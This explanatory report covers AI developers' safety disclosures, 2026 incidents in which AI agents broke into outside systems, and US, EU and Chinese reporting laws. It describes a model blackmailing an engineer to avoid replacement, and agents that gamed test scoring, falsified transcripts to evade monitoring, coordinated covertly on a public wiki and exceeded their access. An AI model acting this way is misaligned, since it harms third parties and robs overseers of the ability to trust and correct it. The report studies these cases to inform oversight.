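The grades depend heavily on who awards them. Several reviewers are prominent advocates of stricter control over AI. The institute also keeps their individual grades confidential, so a reader can't tell whether a C reflects agreement or an average of an A and an F. The transparency index is easier to check because its criteria are published point by point. But it isn't meant to measure whether a company is being careful enough, which is what most people would ask.

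### Inside a system card and a risk report

Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4 and the smaller Sonnet 4 in May 2025. Both models are old now, but the card is a good example of what such documents contain. It runs to about 120 pages, with roughly one paragraph on the training data. Anthropic lists public internet text, data from other companies and paid contractors, conversations from users who had agreed to share them, and AI-generated text. It doesn't name the main sources or give the amounts, and it omits the models' sizes and the computing power used to train them.

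Most of the card describes tests. Anthropic's staff checked whether the models refused harmful requests, whether hidden instructions on a web page could hijack them, and how well they could help with biological weapons, hacking and AI research. In one test, Opus 4 read fictional emails revealing that it was about to be replaced and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. In one version of this test, it tried to blackmail him in 84% of runs.

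Anthropic designed many of these tests itself, but outsiders contributed. SecureBio supplied some of the biology questions. Apollo Research examined an early version of Opus 4 and advised against releasing it, even inside the company, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published that advice although it reflected badly on its product. It said it had since largely fixed the underlying fault, but readers could not verify the fix themselves.

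In a risk report, a company makes a case about how dangerous its AI is. In a pilot report from October 2025, Anthropic assessed the risk that its model Opus 4 would sabotage the company's work or help to cause a catastrophe through its own misbehaviour. Anthropic argued that the model probably had no consistent harmful goals, and that it wasn't capable enough to carry out a complicated plan unnoticed. It concluded that the risk was very low but not negligible. METR reviewed the report and agreed with the conclusion, but criticised parts of the reasoning.

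Unlike a list of scores, this format lets a critic accept one part of the argument, such as the claim that the model is bad at hiding its actions, and still reject another, such as the claim about its goals. But the facts behind each step come from inside the company, and the public version of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report leaves out some of what is in the private one.

### What the companies promised

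In July 2023, as part of a set of voluntary commitments to the White House, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish a report on each significant new model they released to the public, covering its capabilities, limits and safety tests. The promise applied to models more powerful than GPT-4 and the other leading models of the time, and set no deadline for the reports.

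Sixteen companies made further promises at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They said they would publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025, and would not develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below the thresholds they had set. The signatories included Mistral, xAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu, now called Z.ai.

The most public test of the White House promise came on 25 March 2025, when Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available, calling it experimental. Google published a model card (its name for a system card) about three weeks later, too late to help people already using the model decide whether to trust it. The first version of the card was six pages long and gave few details of the safety tests.

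OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. This was a defensible reading of the 2023 promise, since GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4 but not the most capable model at the time. The promise's wording is weak, however, because a company that decides for itself which models count can avoid reporting without clearly breaking the promise. OpenAI published some safety results on a public web page a month later.

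DeepSeek had signed neither set of promises. When it released its R1 model in January 2025, it published the weights and an unusually detailed account of the training, but no results from safety tests. It added a safety evaluation in September, when *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the paper. How much a company discloses about its engineering is therefore a poor guide to how much it discloses about its models' dangers. Similarly, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta averaged only 30 points on the transparency index, although all three let people download their models' weights.

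Companies have since published more about safety while weakening some of their commitments. By June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published or updated fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines in America and Europe approached. Z.ai still had none two years after the Seoul summit, and the institute's reviewers were still urging Mistral to publish a full one. The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold. Some of these pledges now depend on what competitors do.

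Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) presents this as a sign that the voluntary system is eroding before governments have built a lasting replacement. That seems right about the promises to stop. Publication didn't prevent the retreat, but it still helped, because the reviewers could compare the old pledges with the new ones and name the companies that had retreated.

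### What a stock-market listing adds

American law requires a company that sells shares to the public to file a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission, describing its business, finances and risks. Investors can sue over an important falsehood or omission, and an independent accountant has to audit the annual accounts, but a system card has neither safeguard. The commission doesn't vouch for what a registration statement says. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, carries the standard notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy" of the prospectus.

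Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November after the largest initial public offering on record (The Tech Portal, *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since*, 2026). The company set aside up to 20% of the offering for ordinary investors (Revell, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*, 2026), so many of the people with a financial reason to read the filing are not professionals.

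The filing is most informative about money. In an amended version of 2 November, Anthropic disclosed commitments of about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* reports that the original included contracts for at least $110 billion with Amazon over ten years and up to $120.5 billion with SpaceXAI by 2029. These disclosures are a real gain, because the transparency index found that computing power was among the subjects companies were most secretive about. But the sums cover the whole company, so readers can't work out how much went into training any one model.

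Anthropic also had to explain who controls it. Its seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1% of the vote on most matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The Tech Portal points out that public shareholders can't outvote either group. Shareholders who dislike what they read can sell their shares but can't make the company change course.

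Risks to the business take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. SpaceX used 38 pages in its own filing, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. Anthropic tells investors that AI could advance "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models". It also says that models might resist shutdown or resort to blackmail, and that a model used to build its successor could pass on flaws that are hard to detect, as CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, Anthropic admits that deciding whether a model is safe enough to release is a judgement call, and that it can't guarantee it will get it right.

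These passages are less candid than they sound. Companies going public routinely list everything that might go wrong, partly because warned investors will find it harder to sue. In the reported passages, Anthropic gives no probabilities or test results, and its blackmail warning has less detail than the system card it published in 2025.

Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the company counts harm to other people only where it could become a cost to shareholders. He finds one passing mention of overreliance on AI and none of workers losing their skills. He proposes a separate "Public Risk Statement" that would cover harms to everyone else and give evidence of which safeguards have worked. Chakravorti has an interest in the idea, because he runs a register of AI harms that he suggests as a source for such a statement.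 But his complaint about the filing is fair, since a prospectus is written for people deciding whether to buy shares.

Zvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thinks Anthropic plays down the danger, mentioning threats to human survival only briefly to look like a normal company. He finds the business plan more revealing. As he reads it, Anthropic intends to use its AI to build better AI, and tells investors it will lose to its rivals if it can't. Its commercial future would then depend on internal deployment, the stage outsiders see least.

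Google, Amazon and Meta have been publicly traded for many years, and all three were in the middle group of the transparency index. Meta's score halved while it was filing regular reports to investors. Publicly traded companies must report their financial results every quarter and promptly disclose certain major events, including cyberattacks that would matter to shareholders. No such requirement specifically covers alarming results in a model's safety tests, so investors may never hear about them if they don't threaten the company's finances.

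## How do failures inside AI companies become public?

Companies choose when to publish a system card, but a victim, a reporter or an employee may reveal an accident before the company is ready. The accidents of 2026 provide examples. In most of them, AI agents being trained or tested got into other organisations' computers or used them without permission.

In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. A month earlier, an unreleased OpenAI model had obtained non-public statistics from Medicare, Australia's national health insurance system. OpenAI says the model did not reach any personal health records, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026). Other OpenAI agents spent weeks exchanging messages on DseWiki, a little-used German site for programmers, where they shared tips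 for cheating on their tasks. Nairametrics' *OpenAI agents hijack German website, share tactics to evade detection* (2026) also describes how three versions of Anthropic's Claude compromised the live systems of three organisations after a configuration error gave the models internet access. Google, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, have also acknowledged incidents.

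| Event | When it happened | When the company knew | When outsiders learned of it | Who revealed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 16 July | Hugging Face; OpenAI admitted its role on 21 July |
| OpenAI model enters the Medicare portal | 18 June | August | Government: 10 September (84 days later); public: late September | OpenAI told the government, and the prime minister told the public |
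| OpenAI agents take over DseWiki | 24 May to 2 July | Disputed | 4 September | Independent researchers and Reuters |
| Anthropic models breach three organisations in tests | From April | Not established | 30 July | Anthropic |
| Google's incident | May | Not established | September | A press report, which Google confirmed |
| Meta's incident | Months before Meta reported it | Not established | August | Meta |
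| OpenAI's and another developer's models exceed their limits in AISI tests | From 25 July | 3 August (OpenAI) | 4 August | AISI and OpenAI |

The date a company learned of a failure is the hardest to establish, because usually only the company can supply it. OpenAI did not say when it learned about DseWiki. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly ran their own message board* (Nolan, 2026) recounts that unnamed employees told Reuters they had known for weeks. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of Congress had written to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and by their account the company refused to answer.

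Anthropic and Meta disclosed their accidents themselves, but only after Hugging Face and OpenAI had made such accidents headline news. OpenAI found the Medicare breach while reviewing its training records in response to the attack on Hugging Face. Hugging Face's notice in July may therefore have led to several of the later disclosures, and the public might have heard much less if the first victim had been an organisation with weaker security.

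Failures became public fastest when an outsider noticed the problem and understood it. Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days after it ended. AISI noticed its own incident on 28 July, and OpenAI (2026) published an account a week later, the day after AISI told the company. The evidence on DseWiki, by contrast, was open to anyone for more than three months. A moderator started deleting the agents' posts on 2 June, according to the timeline in Willison's *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), but the connection to OpenAI became public only when researchers searched for stray AI agents in August.

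### Why the Australian government waited 84 days

The 84-day Medicare delay had two parts. OpenAI took at least 44 days, until August, to notice what its model had done. It then waited between 10 and 40 days before telling the government by emailing a publicly listed address. Better monitoring would have helped OpenAI notice sooner, and a duty to notify victims would have shortened the wait that followed.

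The government was slow as well. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach about two weeks after the email arrived, and emails and texts later released to parliament show delays among officials in Canberra (Information Age, *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026). Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in October and said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and would support mandatory reporting of breaches.

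OpenAI had already published a voluntary reporting framework on 16 September. Any employee may flag a case, and the company's safety and alignment teams decide whether to publish it. OpenAI aims to report simple cases within six business days and those that need a little investigation within twelve (Gulf News, *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*). It set no deadline for complex cases, especially those that affect other organisations. The Hugging Face attack would have been one of these (The Korea Times, *OpenAI plans regular reports on unexpected AI behavior*, 2026), so there is no reporting deadline for the incidents with the most serious consequences for outsiders.

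Even so, the framework would be a clear improvement if OpenAI kept to it. The company published six earlier cases along with it, and Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists when OpenAI discovered each one. OpenAI made the most recent discovery 38 days before publication and had known about several cases for 114 days. In one case, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* appears to date this case to October 2025. If so, OpenAI took about seven months to discover it.

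### The incidents nobody has reported

Published cases are a poor guide to how often AI systems misbehave, because undisclosed incidents can't be counted. At the Australian inquiry, OpenAI agreed that the Medicare breach might never have come to light without its email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that the company has since informed more than 100 organisations about its agents' activity.

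Other lists count different kinds of incident. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' wishes, escaped from test environments or faked results (The Decoder, *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*). Some of these cases harmed nobody outside the company, while a single breach can affect many organisations. Adding the lists together would count some incidents twice and still miss unreported ones.

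Comparing companies by the incidents they report is just as unreliable. OpenAI has admitted to more incidents than its rivals, but it is also reviewing its agents' activity back to November 2025. A developer that never checked its records would have nothing to report and might look safer. A rise in reports over the summer could mean that agents were misbehaving more, that people were looking harder, or both.

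### What investigators learned about the Hugging Face attack

The Hugging Face attack is the best test so far of whether outsiders can investigate such an incident. OpenAI let in two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, while its own investigation was still running. They planned to spend two days at its offices but spent six, over three visits. METR took no payment, although OpenAI gave the team free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the evidence.

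According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI gave the investigators more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts of individual agents' actions and written reasoning. The investigators also spoke at some length with nine OpenAI researchers.

At first the investigators had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. They pointed out the gaps, and by the third visit OpenAI had supplied a much fuller set. To check it, they picked 100 of the agents' messages at random and looked for the transcript in which each was written. They concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the main message board. Investigators could also randomly sample a wider range of a company's records to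 estimate how many incidents it has missed or kept quiet about, but no developer is known to have allowed this.

Earlier public reports had suggested that one or two agents attacked Hugging Face, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). METR found instead that about 700 agents joined the attack, out of about 1,200 that had communicated with each other even though OpenAI had meant to keep them apart.

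The investigators also found a likely motive. The designers of the hacking test had unintentionally included many tasks that were impossible to complete as instructed. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for ways to trick the automated scoring, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. They believed the scoring system would check their transcripts for signs of cheating, so they worked hard to falsify the record. According to METR, OpenAI was not running any such check. About 7% of the transcripts contained false entries, but the ones METR found were small and obvious trials.

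The report also shows that OpenAI had a warning before the attack on Hugging Face. On 4 July, agents overloaded one of the company's internal systems and caused an outage. OpenAI investigated, fixed a flaw that had given the agents administrator access, and approved new tests on 7 July. The attack began four days later.

The investigators could not question the main model involved or run new tests on it, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had to ask OpenAI for data instead of searching its systems themselves. Under the agreed terms, they did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its plans to prevent a repeat, and they did not study how the agents had learned to behave this way. They also did not examine the agents' use of other message boards since May or a break-in to OpenAI's own systems that continued after 13 July.

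Many of the transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so the investigators gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators caught several mistakes in the agents' work and noticed that the agents tended to interpret the behaviour they reviewed charitably. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out deliberate deception.

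The DseWiki incident became public nine days after METR published its report. In *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz accuses OpenAI of preventing the investigators from examining the case. METR had disclosed that there were earlier message boards it had not examined, so readers knew part of what was missing, but they could not have known that the agents had taken over somebody else's website. METR had itself called for broader investigations, in which outsiders could run the models involved and study their training data. The Hugging Face team examined its questions carefully, but OpenAI had agreed to those questions in advance and set the dates they covered.

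### What employees can reveal

The researchers who found the messages on DseWiki could make a strong case that OpenAI's agents had written them. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to the company. But they could not find out what managers knew, and Reuters relied on employees for that. Engadget's *Rogue OpenAI agents took over a German coding forum*, which summarizes the Reuters story, says some staff wanted to investigate the wiki more closely but met resistance, including from OpenAI's legal advisers. OpenAI called the claim about its lawyers false. Since the employees were anonymous, the public has little basis for deciding whom to believe.

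Employees can have financial reasons not to speak publicly about their company. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left without signing, expecting to lose about 85% of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he was embarrassed by them. OpenAI released most former employees from the agreement not to criticise it and said it had never taken back anyone's shares.

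A month later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter called "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them, including all four who still worked at OpenAI, did not give their names. The letter asked AI companies to:

- stop using agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation;
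- support a culture of open criticism, as long as staff protect trade secrets;
- refrain from punishing people who go public after other channels have failed.

The signatories argued that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly protect people who report illegal acts, and many of the dangers that worried them were legal.

California has since closed part of this gap. A state law known as SB 53, in effect since January 2026, bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The protection covers only staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, and only when they report to a federal authority,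 the state's attorney general or suitable people inside the company. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

These provisions would probably not protect an employee who told a reporter about DseWiki, because the incident fell far short of that level of harm and a newspaper is not on the list of recipients. Other laws fill some of the gaps. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report suspected lawbreaking to the authorities, and federal law protects staff at publicly traded companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained that federal protection when the company went public. A bill that Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in 2025 would go further and protect AI workers nationwide who report serious dangers, even if nobody has broken a law.

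### California's lawsuit

On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the complaint, OpenAI told Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that this is more than OpenAI has disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers have found. The state also accuses OpenAI of stonewalling its investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up.

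No court has ruled on these allegations. The figure of 80 comes from OpenAI's own reports, and IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) cautions that it does not mean 80 confirmed cyberattacks. Without a list of the cases, the public cannot tell how many resembled the Hugging Face case and how many ended before they affected anyone.

OpenAI responded that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem that every major AI developer has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published, its stronger safeguards and its new reporting framework (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company would continue to share information with Bonta's office. OpenAI has published more about its failures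 than it had to, but the public learned of the 80 cases from the state's complaint.

California is asking a judge to order changes at OpenAI, make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and make each defendant pay $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 cases as one violation, each defendant would owe only $200,000, but courts can count violations in ways that produce far larger totals. Whatever the outcome, other developers may conclude that admitting failures is risky, since OpenAI's own admissions are now part of the evidence against it.

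### How aviation gets people to report mistakes

The aviation industry has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly hit the same mountain on the same approach. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

America's aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration, set up a national reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences, so the space agency NASA took over collecting the reports the next year. Anyone involved in a flight, such as a pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller, can send NASA a report. Analysts may phone the reporter with questions. They then remove identifying details, warn the industry about urgent hazards, and add many of the reports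 to a public database.

Pilots have a practical reason to take part, because the FAA does not use the reports to punish people, and a pilot who reports an accidental violation within ten days can usually avoid a fine or suspension. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can demand records and decide for itself what to examine.

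AI companies could use something similar. ITPro reports that misconfigurations at one testing firm, Irregular, led to incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. An early warning from the first company to notice might have spared the others, much as United's warning might have saved the TWA flight.

But AI lacks several conditions that make the aviation reporting system work. It has no equivalent of NASA, a trusted official body that collects reports and cannot punish anyone. An OpenAI employee who uses the company's new framework reports to the company, and one who goes to the attorney general reports to someone who may sue it. Anonymity would also be difficult. American airlines operate thousands of flights a day, so a report without names could describe any of them, but only a few companies could have lost control of 700 agents at once. Removing enough detail to hide the company might make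 the report useless to everyone else.

Immunity would also be less useful to AI companies than to pilots, who value it because the FAA may discover and punish a violation anyway. An American AI developer that keeps an incident quiet often breaks no reporting rule, as Nolan found in the DseWiki case, so it gains little from a promise of leniency. Publicity can also lead to lawsuits and expose technical secrets. METR admits that worry about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future affected judgement calls during the editing of its report, though it stands by its conclusions.

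Pilots often report their own mistakes and fear the regulator, while AI employees are more likely to report something a model did or a decision by management, and have more to fear from their employer. Copying aviation's promise of leniency from the regulator would therefore do little for AI employees, who would need secure protection against being fired or sued by the company.

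## What do laws and pending bills require?

Since January 2026, California has required developers of the largest AI models to report some of their most serious failures to state officials. Since August, the European Union has been able to fine developers that withhold information from its regulator. Under most of these rules, officials receive the details, while the public usually gets a safety policy, a document with each model release and, much later, an anonymized summary of accidents.

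The table compares the main laws with the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill before Congress, and the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement. The American laws and the bill define a frontier model by the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, with a threshold of 10²⁶ (a one followed by 26 zeros).

| Measure | Whom it covers | What the public gets | What officials get, and when | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
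|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **SB 53**, California, in force since January 2026 | Frontier developers, with heavier duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | Safety framework; report at each release | Critical incidents within 15 days; risks of internal use about every three months | State officials; no compulsory audit | $1 million per violation |
| **RAISE Act**, New York, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | Much the same documents | Critical incidents within 72 hours; registration | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
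| **SB 315**, Illinois, audits from 2028 | Frontier developers | Rules closely related to California's | Rules closely related to California's | Independent auditor, every year | Not established |
| **EU AI Act** and its code of practice, fines since August 2026 | Providers of general-purpose models in the EU, with heavier duties above 10²⁵ operations | Summary of training data; safety summaries in some cases | Full safety framework and model report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days | The AI Office, and often outside evaluators | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
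| **Generative AI rules**, China, since 2023 | Public services that could influence opinion | List of services that have filed | Security assessment before launch | Cyberspace Administration of China | Suspension, plus fines under other laws |
| **FRONTIER Act**, a bill | Three tiers of frontier developer | Safety framework, release reports and redacted audits | Critical incidents within 72 hours; risks of internal use every three months | Yearly auditor; a licensed verifier for the biggest companies | $1 million per violation per day; $10 million for defying an emergency order |
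| **White House Accord**, voluntary | Six companies | No legal duty | No legal duty | An external auditor and a board committee | None |

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 requires developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue to publish and follow a safety framework. The state's attorney general can sue those that ignore their own frameworks. The companies that made similar promises in Seoul in 2024 faced no legal penalty for breaking them.

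The law doesn't specify how strict the framework must be. Each company sets its own danger thresholds, so a vague framework is easier to comply with than an ambitious one.

Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, must publish a report by the time it releases a new model. A three-week delay like Google's with Gemini 2.5 Pro would now break the law if the model were above the threshold. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk and say how much outside evaluators were involved. Companies may remove trade secrets and anything that would endanger security or the public, but they must describe what they removed and why.

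Officials see somewhat more than the public does. About every three months, large developers send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, so journalists can't get them through a records request.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to bring it close to California's law. The main differences are that companies must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, and that the reports go to a new office inside the department that regulates New York's banks and insurers. Large developers must also register with that office and name their owners.

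Neither state makes a company hire an outside auditor. Illinois was the first state to require this, with yearly audits starting in 2028 to check whether developers comply with its safeguards, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic helped negotiate the Illinois law. OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane, calls the approach "reverse federalism", meaning that states with matching laws can create a national standard before Congress acts. Companies that help write a law may also keep it from requiring much beyond what they already do.

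Two California bills, neither of which was law at the start of 2026, concern the certifiers and auditors of AI. The 2025 version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models a defence against some lawsuits over harm those models caused. AB 1405, which the state Assembly passed in 2025, would require AI auditors to enrol with the state, give the public a way to report their misconduct, and bar them from taking a job with a company soon after auditing it.

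### What Europe's regulator sees

The EU AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based. It presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of a model meeting that condition.

Companies must publish a summary of their training data. The European Commission's template for the summary includes a list of the web domains that supplied the most material, generally the top 10% by volume. Few companies disclosed that much to the transparency index. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

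Most of the safety evidence goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. A code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how companies can comply with the Act. Signatories give the AI Office their full safety framework and, normally by the time of release, a report on each systemic-risk model that explains why they consider its risks acceptable. They must publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk. The AI Office can therefore read much more than its Californian counterpart, but EU law may give the public less information than SB 53 requires companies to post on their websites.

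The code also requires outside evaluation of systemic-risk models, unless the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process, or the company searched early and properly but found no qualified evaluator. Both exceptions are sensible, though the company is the first to judge whether it meets them.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. The Act still binds companies that don't sign, but they have to show some other way of complying.

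Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict or withdraw a model. The maximum fine for a company with $40 billion in yearly turnover would be $1.2 billion. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so the same company would face that total only after 1,200 violations.

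### China's checks before launch

Since August 2023, China has required the provider of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion to carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China before releasing it to the public. A national standard describes the tests. They include a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. Many of the risks concern political content, such as incitement to subvert the state, so passing gives little indication of whether a model could escape its developer's control. The regulator publishes a list of services that have filed (302 by the end of 2024) but not their test results. The rules don't cover models that a company uses only internally.

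### One incident under three sets of rules

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a large American developer discovers that an agent falsified its own logs to get past the company's monitoring and then broke into the network of a German hospital chain. The company has signed the European code, and the agent was running on a model the company had already released in Europe. Nobody is hurt, and the hospitals keep working. The company concludes that the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

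| Latest date | Who learns of it | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4 March 2027 | New York's AI office | RAISE Act: 72 hours |
| 6 March 2027 | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Code of practice: five days for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| 16 March 2027 | California's Office of Emergency Services | SB 53: 15 days |
| January 2028 | The public | California's yearly report, which combines incidents and leaves out names |

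The table leaves out the hospital chain because none of these rules requires the developer to inform the chain. European data protection law gives a hospital 72 hours to notify the authorities of a breach of patient records, starting when the hospital learns of it.

The American deadlines also depend on how the company judges the deception. Under California's SB 53, losing control of a model or having its weights stolen counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Deceiving the developer counts without any injury, but only if it shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. New York's amended definitions largely follow California's. If the company decided that this agent's deception showed no such risk, it might not have to report it to either state.

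Some reporting deadlines depend on whether an incident causes or risks death. California requires a developer to alert the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The European code allows ten days to report a death and five to report a cybersecurity breach, presumably because it can take longer to establish that a model was involved in a death.

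The European duty might not apply if the company had never released the model, because the AI Act excludes research and testing before a model reaches the market. The two state laws do cover internal use.

All three reporting deadlines start when the company discovers the incident, so they would not have shortened the 44 days or more that OpenAI took to notice that its model had accessed the Medicare portal. Even if that breach had counted as a critical incident, OpenAI would have had to report it only to California officials, who have no duty to tell the Australian government.

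### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The FRONTIER Act would create a federal version of the state laws and add more outside checking. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced it on 23 July 2026. It grew out of their Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft that they had split into separate bills, as Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, describes. The House bill has three tiers, and each company also has the duties of any tier below its own:

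- **Frontier developers** have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, or started to. They would publish a report with each release and send critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security within 72 hours.
- **Large frontier developers** have also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. They would register, publish and follow a safety framework, hire an auditor every year, and report on the risks of internal use about every three months.
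- **Very large frontier developers** have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. They would have to retain an "independent verification organization" with a licence from the Under Secretary.

Counting spending as well as revenue covers companies that invest heavily but sell little. SB 53's large-developer duties would not apply to a company with $100 million in yearly revenue and $5 billion in development costs. A well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell would still fall outside the upper tiers of both.

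The bill defines a critical incident more broadly than California does. Its definition would cover any loss of control over a frontier model, even without an injury, and any unauthorised access to the model's weights. The hospital break-in would therefore probably be reportable even if the company saw no wider danger in it. Reports would be confidential, though state attorneys general could opt in to receive them and to sue over violations.

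The yearly auditor would check whether a company had followed its own framework, while the licensed verifier would check whether the framework and the company's other safeguards were good enough. No American state law requires anyone outside the company to make that second judgement. The Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements for frameworks, so a company couldn't satisfy the auditor by promising very little.

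Verifiers would send a report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, at least every six months. The company would have 14 days to describe its corrections, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether they were adequate. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company would publish a summary and a redacted copy. If a verifier found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. An emergency suspension order would initially last up to 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only after making a new finding.

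The standard verifiers would apply is questionable. Under the bill, safeguards are acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of each. A verifier could therefore approve a model with a real chance of killing thousands of people if the expected medical or economic benefits were large enough. The bill has no method for comparing benefits with risk, so verifiers with different views on AI's promise could reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

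The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them. Developers keep finding ways to train more capable models with the same computing power, so a model trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations may one day be dangerous, and only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

OpenAI supports the bill's requirement for independent audits but has not endorsed the whole bill, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. The first frameworks and audits would be due a year after the bill became law, and verification would be due up to a year after the government licensed its first verifier.

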